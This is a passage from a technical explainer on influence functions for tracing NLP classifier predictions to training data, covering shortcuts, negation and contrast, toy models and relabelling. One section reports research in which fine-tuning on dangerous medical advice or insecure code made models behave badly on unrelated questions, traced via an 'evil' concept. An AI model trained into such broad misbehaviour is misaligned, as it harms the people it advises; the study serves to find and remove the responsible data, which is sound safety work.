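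Large residuals alone can't explain the high HANS figures, because the same 10,000 training pairs, with the same residuals, produced the much lower figure for MNLI.

Han and colleagues take that lower figure as a sign that the model relies less on overlap for natural text. The choice of queries could also explain it, since every HANS pair has complete overlap and most MNLI pairs don't. An influence score depends partly on how similarly the model represents two texts, so high-overlap training pairs should have stronger scores for high-overlap queries. Repeating the test on MNLI pairs with complete overlap would separate the two explanations. The samples are also small, with 30 HANS pairs and 50 MNLI pairs.

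Because the formula squares the scores, a few training examples with extreme scores can determine the coefficient *a*, and such examples are common. Repeating the fit with ranks instead of scores would show whether this is happening. The linear coefficient *b* is also worth checking. A word such as "best" probably appears mostly in favourable reviews, so it would cluster at one end of the ranking, and *b* would capture that better than *a*.

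### From a pattern to a cause

Han and colleagues caution that a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shortcut. The pattern may accompany the feature that the model uses. Their query about the manager and the secretary, described earlier, has complete overlap, but it also reverses the order of the two people. One of its top supporting pairs also has both overlap and a reversal, with "Do it now, think 'bout it later" becoming "Don't think about it now, just do it". We can't tell from the list of influential examples alone which of the two the model uses.

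Even "necessary" may be too strong, because an example that the model fits almost perfectly has a tiny residual and so a tiny score. If a shortcut works well, the model will fit most of the examples that taught it, so they may be missing from the top of the list. The exceptions to the shortcut, which the model gets wrong, will rank high instead. A developer who finds many opposing examples with the same feature should therefore suspect a shortcut, even if few supporting examples contain that feature.

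Editing the input gives more direct evidence. For the suspense drama, three edits would test the idea that the model treats "handsome" as praise:

- Replace "handsome" with "good-looking", which keeps the meaning. A large fall in the positive margin would suggest that the model depends on the word itself.
- Insert "handsome" into other negative reviews and see whether their positive margins rise.
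- Make an equally small change to a different word, to show how much any edit moves the margin.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used this kind of comparison on a classifier of toxic tweets. Highlighting the training tweets that influenced its errors produced the list "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Masking "@" changed 10.5% of predictions on tweets that contained it, "!" changed 7.6% and "white" changed 33.3%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The result for "@" is good evidence of a shortcut, since mentioning another user isn't toxic. The result for "white" is harder to interpret, because the list suggests that the word often appeared in the insult "white trash", and a good classifier should change its prediction when half of an insult is masked.

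An edit can also expose a more abstract pattern. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that the influential examples for errors often shared the query's structure. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top example was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" This similarity prompted them to rewrite every test question of this form. Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" should not change the answer, but the prediction changed in 10% of cases. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse the answer, but only 23% of the predictions changed.

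*UNMASK* (2026) searches for shortcuts statistically and then tests them with edits. On MNLI, removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by an average of 15 points, and the test reached the same conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa in all three training runs. This supports Han and colleagues' suspicion with a different method. Of the ten features identified statistically, edits confirmed six for both models and another three for BERT alone, so a correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that every model will use it.

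Removing shared words from an inference pair can also remove the evidence for entailment, so a person should check that the correct label still applies.

An edit can show that a model uses a feature, but not where the model learned it. BERT may have associated "handsome" with praise before training on any labelled reviews. Testing this requires removing the feature from the training data and retraining the model.

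### Removing a known property from the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one generative language model on a full dataset and another on the same data without the sentences that their filter found to contain any of four grammatical patterns. They tested both models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and the ungrammatical "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full data picked the correct sentence, it had presumably learned the difference from the removed sentences. Influence scores for that query should then rank those sentences highly.

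Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by subtracting its influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, which cancels much of what the two sentences have in common. The table shows the results for a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten training sentences that contained the pattern.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full / filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
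|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negative or similar context ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% / 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% / 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% / 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

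K-FAC approximates the Hessian most closely of the three and does best on every pattern. This is a reason to keep the Hessian when the aim is to identify features. But even with K-FAC, fewer than a third of the top sentences for reflexives contained the pattern.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". A person reading the list would see both direct and indirect evidence and might not recognise the pattern at all. When the top sentences did contain the pattern, between 79% and 99% of them repeated the query's key word, so the scores were much better for finding another "himself" than for finding a different reflexive pronoun.

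BM25, the search-engine formula, found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time. This test was easy for a word-matching method because the researchers had identified reflexives by matching word forms, and the two sentences in each test pair differ only in their pronouns. BM25 tied with the best influence method on question order and did worse on the other two patterns.

The percentages depend on how well the filters worked. In a manual check, the filter for question order had a precision and recall of 0.62, so 38% of the sentences it flagged didn't have the pattern, and it missed 38% of those that did. The 50.4% in the table could therefore be too high or too low. The figures for words that need a negative context are based on only 33 queries, and each model was trained with a single random seed.

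Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for a fact linking two entities, such as Paris and France, mentioned both. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26%. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the entities. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." were also common. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight when the text is very short. The same bias could affect normalised scores on short reviews.

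The exact figures won't apply to classifiers, which learn from labels, but the experimental design will. To test the feature "handsome", a developer could remove every training review that contains the word, retrain with several seeds, find the queries whose predictions change, and check whether the influence scores had ranked the removed reviews highly. With a classifier that trains in five minutes, this takes less than an hour per feature.

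The contrast is useful even without retraining. For reflexives and words that need a negative context, ranking by the correct sentence alone found far fewer relevant examples than ranking by the difference. A developer can create a similar contrast by scoring the suspense drama twice, with and without "handsome":

contrast = score(query, z) − score(query without the word, z)

Scores drop towards zero for training examples that affect the query equally with and without the word "handsome", including many examples with large residuals. The scores should measure influence on the margin between "positive" and "negative" for both versions of the query. If they measured influence on the loss, removing the word would change the query's residual, and the effects of examples unrelated to "handsome" would no longer cancel. The calculation needs only one LiSSA loop, because it can start from the difference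 between the two versions' gradients.

### Attributing to a concept instead of the loss

The loss on a query reflects everything in the text, so a training example can score highly because of a detail that nobody cares about. *Concept Influence* avoids this by explaining how strongly a chosen concept is active inside the model. It represents the concept as a direction *v* in the model's internal vectors. One way to find such a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the internal vectors of texts with the concept from those without it. If *a*(q) is the query's internal vector at one layer, the activation of the concept is *v* · *a*(q), and the score becomes:

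concept score = −∇(*v* · *a*(q)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Only the target of the calculation changes, and the gradients are still taken with respect to the weights. A positive score means that the training example strengthens the concept in the query. The calculation takes 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence. Neither time includes preparing the Hessian.

The researchers fine-tuned two generative language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on four datasets in which half the answers were bad, for example dangerous medical advice or insecure code, because such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the training examples by their influence on a concept labelled "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another language model grade its answers. For Qwen, removing examples ranked by Concept Influence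 reduced the bad behaviour more than removing those ranked by ordinary influence on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples often produced a worse model than training on all of them.

Another analysis compared the two methods' findings by sorting the training examples into topic groups with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal vectors down into many features that are each active on only a few texts. In response to one query about revenge, the model recommended violence and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression highest. This is a single query, but Concept Influence also did better when the researchers removed whole groups and retrained the model.

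Leaving out parts of the formula makes it much faster to compute. The simplest version, Vector Filter, scores each training text by how strongly the concept is active in it, *v* · *a*(z). It took 57 seconds for the same 1,000 examples. It is the concept-level counterpart of similarity search, since it ignores the loss and the Hessian, and it has a similar weakness. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among wrong answers to maths problems, where the connection to "evil" isn't visible in the text.

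For an inference classifier, the concept could be lexical overlap. A developer could train a probe to find the direction that separates MNLI pairs with complete overlap from the rest, then rank the training pairs by how much they strengthen that direction for a misclassified HANS pair. Like the quadratic coefficient, this method requires the developer to suspect a particular feature in advance. It also measures only how strongly the model represents overlap, which can increase without changing the predicted label, so the developer would still need to edit the HANS pair and check whether the prediction changes.

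## Why negation and contrast make predictions hard to trace

A word such as "handsome" tends to push a sentiment prediction the same way wherever it occurs, so the training reviews that contain it are a sensible place to look for the cause. The effect of "not" depends on the words around it. It turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into mild praise, so a classifier has to learn what it does in combination with other words. *Contrastive sentences* such as "dull, but I liked it", whose clauses point to different labels, pose the same problem. Both are common in SST-2, where Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) counted negations in 17.5% of the 6,920 training sentences and the pattern "A but B" in 11.1% (*Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*).

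### How often classifiers get them wrong

Krishna and colleagues tested two models older than BERT, averaging each model's results over 100 training runs. The first is a convolutional network that gives a word the same starting vector in every sentence. The second replaces those vectors with ones from ELMo, an early language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding words.

| Model | All test sentences | Sentences with "but" | Sentences with "but" or a negation |
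|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 86.0% | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| The same network with ELMo | 88.9% | 86.5% | 87.2% |

Although these accuracies are now out of date, they show that most of the extra difficulty went away once the vectors took context into account. The gap between "but" sentences and the whole test set fell from 7.3 points to 2.4.

Some of the remaining errors occur because the sentences are ambiguous or their labels are disputable. Krishna and colleagues asked nine people to rate each of the 447 negated and contrastive test sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For 70 of them, the average rating was between 0.34 and 0.66, which is close to neutral, and for another 4 it contradicted the SST-2 label. "Flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" averaged 0.56. If the training labels are equally uncertain, many contrastive training sentences will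 keep large residuals and rank high for unrelated queries.

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected the 1,113 test sentences that BERT and three older models all misclassified across six English datasets. A quarter of them (277) had wrong labels. The annotators marked 185 sentences as mixing praise and criticism, and nearly a third of these contained "but". They marked 97 as containing a negation, but negation is common, so this count doesn't prove that it is harder to classify than other features.

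Their comparison of correctly classified and misclassified sentences is more useful. The negation applied to something other than the opinion in 80% of the correctly classified sentences that had one, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. The distance between the negation and the opinion word hardly differed (2.5 words against 2.7), so long-range grammar doesn't seem to cause the errors. Barnes and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negations because ignoring them usually works. If so, a mistake on "not good" may come partly from training reviews like "I had not read the book, and the film is excellent", which nobody looking for badly handled negation would suspect.

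Yin, Meng and Chang (2020), in *SentiBERT*, added a component to BERT that combines phrases according to the sentence's grammar. Of their 2,184 test sentences, 325 had one negation word and 34 had two or more. SentiBERT's lead over plain BERT grew with the number of negations, though 34 sentences is a small group. For "X but Y" sentences whose halves had different sentiments, a model succeeded only if it correctly classified X, Y and the whole sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Plain BERT succeeded on 26.1% of these sentences and SentiBERT on 30.7%. This is a strict test, because a model that got each of the three parts right 64% of the time, independently, would score only 26%.

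More recent error analyses still find the problem. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) inserted negations into about 200 short reviews and tested a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that was already fine-tuned on SST-2. The predicted label flipped in only 28.5% of cases, and the model's confidence changed by an average of 0.0145. A careful human reader wouldn't have flipped every label either, because the templates were crude and negating one opinion in a review that contains several needn't reverse the verdict. Still, the tiny change in confidence suggests that the model made little use of the negations.

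*From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 16.8% on IMDB reviews with complex negation, compared with 7.9% on standard reviews. The models often classified "not without its advantage" as negative and gave too much weight to criticism in mixed reviews. However, the transformer models read at most 128 tokens of each review, so they would have missed any verdict at the end of a longer one. In *Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training for Arabic Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2025), a hotel-review model made a similar mistake with contrast when it missed praise for a good breakfast that came after "bad" and "expensive".

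Encoders can learn negation when their training examples depend on it. Tan and Blanco (2026) found in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* that BERT and RoBERTa exceed 99% accuracy on several negation-focused inference tests after fine-tuning on matching data. On CondaQA, a harder set of questions about negated passages, BERT-large got only 46.8% right. The 99% result suggests that many failures come from the contents of the training data, and influence functions should be able to find causes of this kind.

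### A toy model of "not good"

A classifier with only three inputs can show why the search is difficult. The inputs are a polarity *p*, which is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad"; a negation *n*, which is 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise; and their product *pn*. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Without the product, no choice of weights can classify all four of "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" correctly.

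The model correctly classifies the query "not good" as negative. Without the Hessian, the influence score is the agreement between the residuals times the similarity of the two vectors. If every residual has the same size, the agreement is +1 for matching labels and −1 for different ones.

| Training text | Label | *p*, *n*, *pn* | Similarity to the query | Score | Score without the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
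| "good" | Positive | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "bad" | Negative | −1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "not good" | Negative | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +3 | +2 |
| "not bad" | Positive | −1, 1, −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Two of these signs are the opposite of what the labels suggest. "Bad" has the same label as the query but opposes the prediction, because training on "bad" raises the polarity weight and makes every "good" more positive, including the one in "not good". "Not bad" has the opposite label but supports the prediction, because it trains the model to reverse polarity after "not". Someone who sorted the ranking by label would probably mistake "not bad" for an annotation error.

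The totals cause a different problem. Three copies of "not good" contribute +9 and ten plain reviews contribute −10, so the plain reviews have more influence as a group. None of them would stand out in a top-ten list, because each is only a third as strong as a single "not good". Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BERT's inference errors.

Plain reviews usually far outnumber negated ones. In the SST-2 sentences, the ratio is nearly five to one. In the version of the dataset that also includes labelled phrases, Krishna and colleagues found negations in 2.0% of the entries, a ratio of 49 to one.

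In practice, residuals aren't equal. Suppose the model fits plain reviews well, with residuals of 0.05, and negated ones badly, with residuals of 0.5. The ten plain reviews then contribute −0.5 in total, and the three copies of "not good" contribute +4.5. The negated reviews also gain influence on other queries. For the query "good", a single "not good" opposes the prediction ten times as strongly as another "good" supports it.

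The odd signs are also less stable than they appear in the table. Adding a bias term raises every similarity by 1 and changes the four scores to −2, 0, +4 and 0. Plain "good" reviews still oppose the prediction and "not good" reviews still support it, but "bad" and "not bad" reviews now have no influence. A single surprising sign in a real ranking is therefore weak evidence.

### What the Hessian changes

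Including the Hessian can remove the plain reviews from the ranking. The table shows this for a training set with five copies each of "good" and "bad" and three each of "not good" and "not bad". The curvature comes from the squared loss in the earlier four-review example. The table keeps the residuals equal and rescales each column so that "not good" scores +3.

| Training text | No Hessian | Damping 1 | Damping 0.1 | No damping |
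|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" or "bad" | −1 | −0.66 | −0.18 | 0 |
| "not good" | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| "not bad" | +1 | +0.48 | +0.04 | 0 |

With no damping, only "not good" reviews influence the query. Deleting a "good" review changes the polarity weight, but the model is still fitted to the negated reviews, so the product weight changes by the same amount in the opposite direction and the prediction for "not good" stays the same.

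The two ends of the table are correct answers to different questions, as are gradient similarity and the full formula in general. The right column shows which reviews the trained toy model's prediction for "not good" depends on.

This works only because the model has a separate weight for the combination. Without this product feature, plain reviews still oppose the prediction no matter how small the damping is, and with little damping "not bad" also opposes it. If a classifier treats "not" as just another mildly negative word, many plain reviews should therefore remain in the ranking even when the Hessian is accurate.

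For BERT, the left-hand columns are probably more realistic, since Han and colleagues' settings may be equivalent to a damping of 30. Heavy damping makes it hard to tell whether plain reviews rank high because the model never learned the exception or because the method couldn't distinguish them from reviews that show it.

### Adding "not" to HANS

Han and colleagues tested negation on natural language inference. They negated the hypothesis by hand in the HANS pairs labelled as entailments. For example, "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor", which changed the correct label to non-entailment. They then fitted the same quadratic curve as before, once for lexical overlap and once for negation. The table gives the average quadratic coefficients.

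| Query | Overlap coefficient | Negation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | +3.05 × 10⁻³ | −1.13 × 10⁻³ |
| Pair with a negated hypothesis | +0.53 × 10⁻³ | +0.27 × 10⁻³ |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model recognises both features and that they compete. Adding one negation word does seem to reorder the ranking. Training pairs with a negation go from unusually rare at the extremes to slightly more common there, and high-overlap pairs lose most of their prominence.

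But the overlap coefficient may have fallen simply because the edit made the query less like a high-overlap pair. All five words of the original hypothesis appear in the premise. In the edited version, "did", "not" and "see" don't, so the overlap drops to four words out of seven, or 57%. "The lawyers did indeed see the professor" would be a good control because it has the same overlap but no negation. If its overlap coefficient also fell to about 0.5 × 10⁻³, competition with negation would explain very little of the coefficient's fall.

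The negation coefficient is also small. If negation is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, then, ignoring the linear term, a training pair whose score is five standard deviations from the average is 0.7 percentage points more likely to contain a negation than a pair with an average score.

A quadratic curve may be the wrong shape for this feature. In the toy model without a bias, both negated texts support the query "not good" and both plain texts oppose it. For the query "good", the plain texts are the ones that support it and the negated texts oppose it. Negated texts would then cluster at one end of the ranking, so the linear coefficient would suit this feature better. Han and colleagues' existing scores would be enough to check this.

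### Sentences with "but"

In a contrastive sentence, the clause after "but" usually decides the label. *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016) formalized this as a rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) gives the example "you can taste it, but there's no fizz", whose negative sentiment comes entirely from the second clause. It found the pattern in 210 of the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, 1,603 of 10,662 sentences in another film-review collection, and 413 of 3,775 customer reviews.

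Krishna and colleagues measured how much the rule helps by adjusting the trained models' predictions to follow it. The convolutional network's accuracy on "but" sentences rose from 78.7% to 83.4%. With ELMo, it rose from 86.5% to 87.2%, which was not statistically significant. The ELMo model had apparently already learned most of the rule from ordinary labelled sentences. The rule also has exceptions, and imposing it lowered average accuracy on the sentences that human raters agreed about most.

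Influence scores can count a training example against a prediction even when the model can learn the rule behind that prediction from it, as a second toy model shows. It has one feature each for "dull", "liked" and "but", and a fourth that is +1 if praise follows "but" and −1 if criticism does. The model classifies the query, "dull, but I liked it", as positive. With equal residuals and no Hessian, another copy of the query scores +4, a plain "liked it" scores +1 and a plain "dull" scores −1. "Liked it, but dull" scores −2, which makes it the strongest opposing example, although the model can learn the same rule about "but" from it.

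Meng and colleagues' method traces a word's saliency to the training data. They applied it to the query "it's not life-affirming – its vulgar and mean, but i liked it", which combines a negation with a contrast. The most salient word for the correct, positive label is "liked". They listed the top training sentences for two models, BERT and a TreeLSTM, an older network that builds a sentence's meaning along its grammatical tree.

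Three of the four sentences shown for the TreeLSTM are plain praise, including "i like it". The fourth is contrastive and says that a sequel is less fresh than the original but has enough high points. For BERT, only one sentence is plain praise, again "i like it". The other three are contrastive, including one that calls a film sillier and shorter than its predecessor "but still a very good time at the cinema".

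If about 11% of the training sentences are contrastive, four random ones would include at least three contrastive sentences, as BERT's list does, only about once in 200 draws. They would include at least one, as the TreeLSTM's list does, 37% of the time. But Meng and colleagues chose this query for illustration and give no count over many queries, so these odds are weak evidence that, in general, BERT learned how "but" works while the TreeLSTM matched words.

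BERT's list doesn't fully fit the rule either. One of its contrastive sentences begins "i liked the movie, but i know i would have liked it more". The praise comes before "but" and the complaint after it, yet Meng and colleagues describe the contrastive examples as sharing the query's positive label. That sentence can't have taught the model that the second clause determines the label. It may rank high just because it contains both "liked" and "but". The method also explains why the model attended to "liked", which is a narrower question than why it classified the whole sentence as positive.

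### Negation inside language models

Research on generative models offers some clues about how networks handle "not". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The range covers both open and commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 (40%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (52%).

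They then looked inside four of the open models in cases where negation worked. In Gemma 3-12B, adding "not" shifted the internal vector at the end of the question in much the same direction whatever the topic. The average cosine similarity to the mean shift reached 0.85 in a middle layer. Subtracting the mean shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later layers responded to the shift by weakening the retrieval of the original answer and promoting a favourite alternative, such as Paris instead of Madrid.

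This looks a lot like the toy model, with a general negation signal that has to cancel the ordinary response. As the toy model would predict, the models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, presumably because the suppression was too weak. Training examples that strengthen the plain association would then make the negated question harder, just as "good" reviews oppose the prediction for "not good". Yoon and colleagues didn't trace anything to training data, and a two-label classifier has no alternative city to choose, so the parallel remains a hypothesis for BERT.

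In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) measured the effect of training examples without an approximate formula. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, on one invented fact at a time and recorded how the loss on other sentences changed. Influence depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. Learning that A belongs to B and that B belongs to C made "A belongs to C" no more likely than "A does not belong to C".

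If that is how fine-tuning works, a ranking that mixes negated and plain sentences may reflect the model accurately rather than a failure of the scores. However, the test made the effect of negation hard to detect, because it averaged the loss over every token and a statement shares nearly all its tokens with its negation. A classifier produces a single label, so one "not" can have a much larger effect.

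### Tracing a minimal pair

Since plain words account for so much of the score, the practical solution is to cancel them out. The subtraction suggested earlier for "handsome" can do this for "not" too. It uses a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in the part under investigation, such as "good" and "not good". For negation and contrast, the procedure looks like this:

1. Write the query with and without the negation, and repair the grammar. For a contrastive sentence, write one version without the "but" clause and another with the two clauses swapped.
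2. Compare the model's margins for the two versions. If removing "not" barely changes the margin, the model is ignoring it, and a list of examples that supposedly taught the effect of "not" would be mostly noise. The training reviews in which "not" is irrelevant are then the better suspects.
3. Compute the difference between the two sets of scores, using the same margin for both versions.
4. Repeat the calculation for an equally small edit that shouldn't reverse anything, such as "really good" in place of "not good". Examples that rank high for both edits are reacting to the change in length or wording.
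5. Sort the training examples into plain and negated, and by label within each group. Report the total score of each group alongside the top ten.

Step 5 needs a broad definition of negation. Tan and Blanco list 214 negation cues, including 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable" and "careless", and 11 phrases, such as "no longer". A search for "not", "never" and "n't" would put all of these in the plain group. Their results suggest that the prefixes and suffixes matter, because extra pretraining on them raised BERT-large's CondaQA accuracy from 46.8% to 50.1%, while extra pretraining on single words like "not" raised it to 48.3%.

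The subtraction works perfectly in the first toy model. Both score columns below show influence on the margin of "negative" over "positive", computed without the Hessian.

| Training text | Score for "not good" | Score for "good" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "not good" | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| "not bad" | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Only the "not good" reviews remain in the difference between the "good" and "not good" versions. Adding a bias doesn't change this, because it affects both versions equally. The "not bad" reviews cancel out along with the plain ones, so the difference finds the examples behind this use of "not" but loses the evidence that the model learned a general rule. Comparing "bad" with "not bad" would find the missing "not bad" reviews.

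The subtraction is less helpful when the Hessian is accurate and the damping is light. The scores for "not good" then already leave out the plain reviews, and subtracting the scores for "good" brings them back. With the training set of 16 texts used above, each plain review would get 0.3 times the score of a "not good" text. The plain reviews belong in the result because the difference explains how far "not" moves the margin, and they help determine where the margin starts. Still, when the damping is light, it is worth reading the query's own ranking first.

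For sentences that contain a contrast, the two edits in step 1 test different things. The next table shows the results of applying both edits to the second toy model, again without the Hessian, with influence measured on the margin of "positive" over "negative".

| Training text | Label | Score for "dull, but I liked it" | Minus the score without the "but" clause | Minus the score with the clauses swapped |
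|---|---|---|---|---|
| "liked it" | Positive | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| "dull" | Negative | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "dull, but liked it" | Positive | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| "liked it, but dull" | Negative | −2 | −1 | +2 |

Removing the "but" clause shows which training examples taught the model to respond to that clause, including the plain reviews that taught it the word "liked". Swapping the clauses changes only the word order, so the plain reviews' influence cancels out. The two contrastive reviews then get equal positive scores, as they should, since both teach that the second clause decides the sentiment. For Meng and colleagues' query, the swapped version would be "I liked it, but it's not life-affirming, it's vulgar and mean". If BERT's contrastive examples still ranked at the top after the subtraction, that would be much better evidence that it had learned the rule than the original list of four.

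The cancellation won't be this clean in a real encoder, because changing one word alters the vectors of all the others. To test whether enough of the signal survives, one can remove the negated reviews with the highest differences, retrain, and compare the result with retraining after removing random negated reviews with the same labels. If the scores identify the right reviews, removing them should shrink the gap between the margins for "good" and "not good" more than the random removal does, even if neither predicted label changes.

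## Correcting a classifier with its influential examples

A developer who has traced the suspense drama's wrong label to a handful of training reviews can correct their labels, delete them, change their weight in training, rewrite them, or train the model further on reviews that oppose the mistake. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the reviews, and often nothing is wrong with them. A correctly labelled positive review of a costume drama can support the error as strongly as a negative review mislabelled as positive, and deleting the correctly labelled one would fix one prediction but remove good data.

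### Correcting labels

Wrong labels are the easiest problem to fix. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam filter's training data and simulated someone checking the emails one at a time and correcting every wrong label. Checking them in order of self-influence (the score an example gets as its own query) repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the highest losses. Random flips probably make the task too easy, though, because they mostly put obviously wrong labels on clear texts, while human annotators make many of their mistakes on hard ones.

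Unusual texts with correct labels also have high self-influence. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), 35.8% of phrases were positive in the 10% of negative examples with the highest self-influence, compared with 23.2% in all negative examples and 14.9% in the 10% with the lowest. Negative sentences that contain praise often use "not" or "but". Someone who deletes or relabels the examples with the highest self-influence without reading them could easily remove the ones from which the model learns how those words affect sentiment.

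Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *InfFeed*, automated the relabelling by taking a vote among the labels of influential examples. They trained BERT on part of the data, found the examples that most influenced its prediction for each text in another part, gave the text the winning label, and trained the model further on the texts with these labels. With weighted votes, macro F1 (an accuracy measure that counts every label equally) rose by 1.8 to 3.4 points on six datasets covering hate speech, stance, irony and sarcasm. The gain on any one dataset is uncertain because each test set had only 500 texts, but the score rose on all six.

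Voting is risky for text with negation. In the earlier toy model, "not bad" supports the negative prediction for "not good", but a vote would count its positive label as evidence that "not good" is positive.

The same paper describes a safer procedure that leaves the decision to people. Banerjee and colleagues used one model to label new data, trained a second model on those labels, and asked annotators to check only the examples that made its predictions on validation data worse. They repeated this until no harmful examples remained. The scores flagged only about one example in 1,000 for correction, yet the final model performed nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels.

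### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the fewest training examples whose deletion would reverse a prediction. They used logistic regression on either word counts or BERT vectors. The simplest version of their method works like this:

1. For every training example, use the influence formula to estimate how deleting it would change the query's predicted probability.
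2. Sort the examples so that those whose deletion pushes hardest towards the other label come first.
3. Add up the estimates from the top until the total would carry the probability across the decision threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Delete the examples counted so far, retrain, and see whether the prediction flips.

A refined version updates the weights as if those examples had been removed, recomputes the estimates, and searches for a smaller subset of them. It needs 2.3 passes on average. The table gives the results for BERT vectors, with the simple version before the slash and the refined one after it. Percentages are shares of all test texts.

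| Task | Training examples | Average set size | Set found | Flip confirmed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 484 / 303 | 79% | 76% / 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 484 / 135 | 9% | 9% / 8% |
| Joy or sadness | 9,025 | 524 / 327 | 83% | 78% / 71% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 546 / 239 | 53% | 49% / 44% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 858 / 569 | 90% | 73% / 68% |

The refined sets are much smaller, but they fail more often. Retraining confirms that 76% to 91% of them work, depending on the task. Both versions stop as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, so even a slight overestimate leaves the prediction unchanged. Adding a few more examples from the list would probably help.

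Results also vary widely around the averages. For many queries, including some with confident predictions, deleting a few dozen examples is enough. The size of the set therefore gives information about a prediction's fragility beyond what the predicted probability provides.

Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use these sets to contest automatic decisions. Their model wrongly classified "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer" as negative. Deleting one negative training review, "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the decision. In another case, an essay about a cyclist deserved an A but didn't get one. Deleting a single training essay about the mood of a memoir would have changed the grade, and the student could reasonably argue that the memoir essay is irrelevant to theirs.

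That argument is weaker than it looks, because correct decisions have flipping sets too. With word counts, the model classified 79% of the film reviews correctly, and deleting training examples reversed 78% of its predictions. At least 57% of the reviews must belong to both groups, so at least about 73% of the reversed predictions were originally correct. A small flipping set is a good reason for a person to review the decision, but it isn't evidence that the decision was wrong. Yang and colleagues also note that several different sets may flip the same prediction, so the two sides of a dispute could cite different examples.

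Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, changed the labels of training examples instead of deleting them. Flipping a prediction this way took smaller sets of examples, often under 2% of the training data, although on the text tasks retraining confirmed the flip for only 51% to 87% of the sets. As the researchers randomly flipped more of the training labels, up to 30%, the average set shrank but accuracy barely changed. Shrinking sets may therefore give an early warning of noisy labels.

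Relabelling is more powerful because its effect doesn't depend on how well the model fits the example. In a two-label output layer, deleting an example removes a pull proportional to its residual, but swapping its label changes the pull by exactly 1, whatever the residual. In the earlier example, deleting the mislabelled complaint lowers the suspense drama's wrong score more than deleting the thriller does. But wrongly labelling the thriller negative would lower the score 4.5 times as much as correcting the complaint's label.

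A search for the smallest relabelling set therefore tends to pick correctly labelled texts that resemble the query. It can measure fragility, but it's a bad way to choose which labels to change.

### Deleting planted examples

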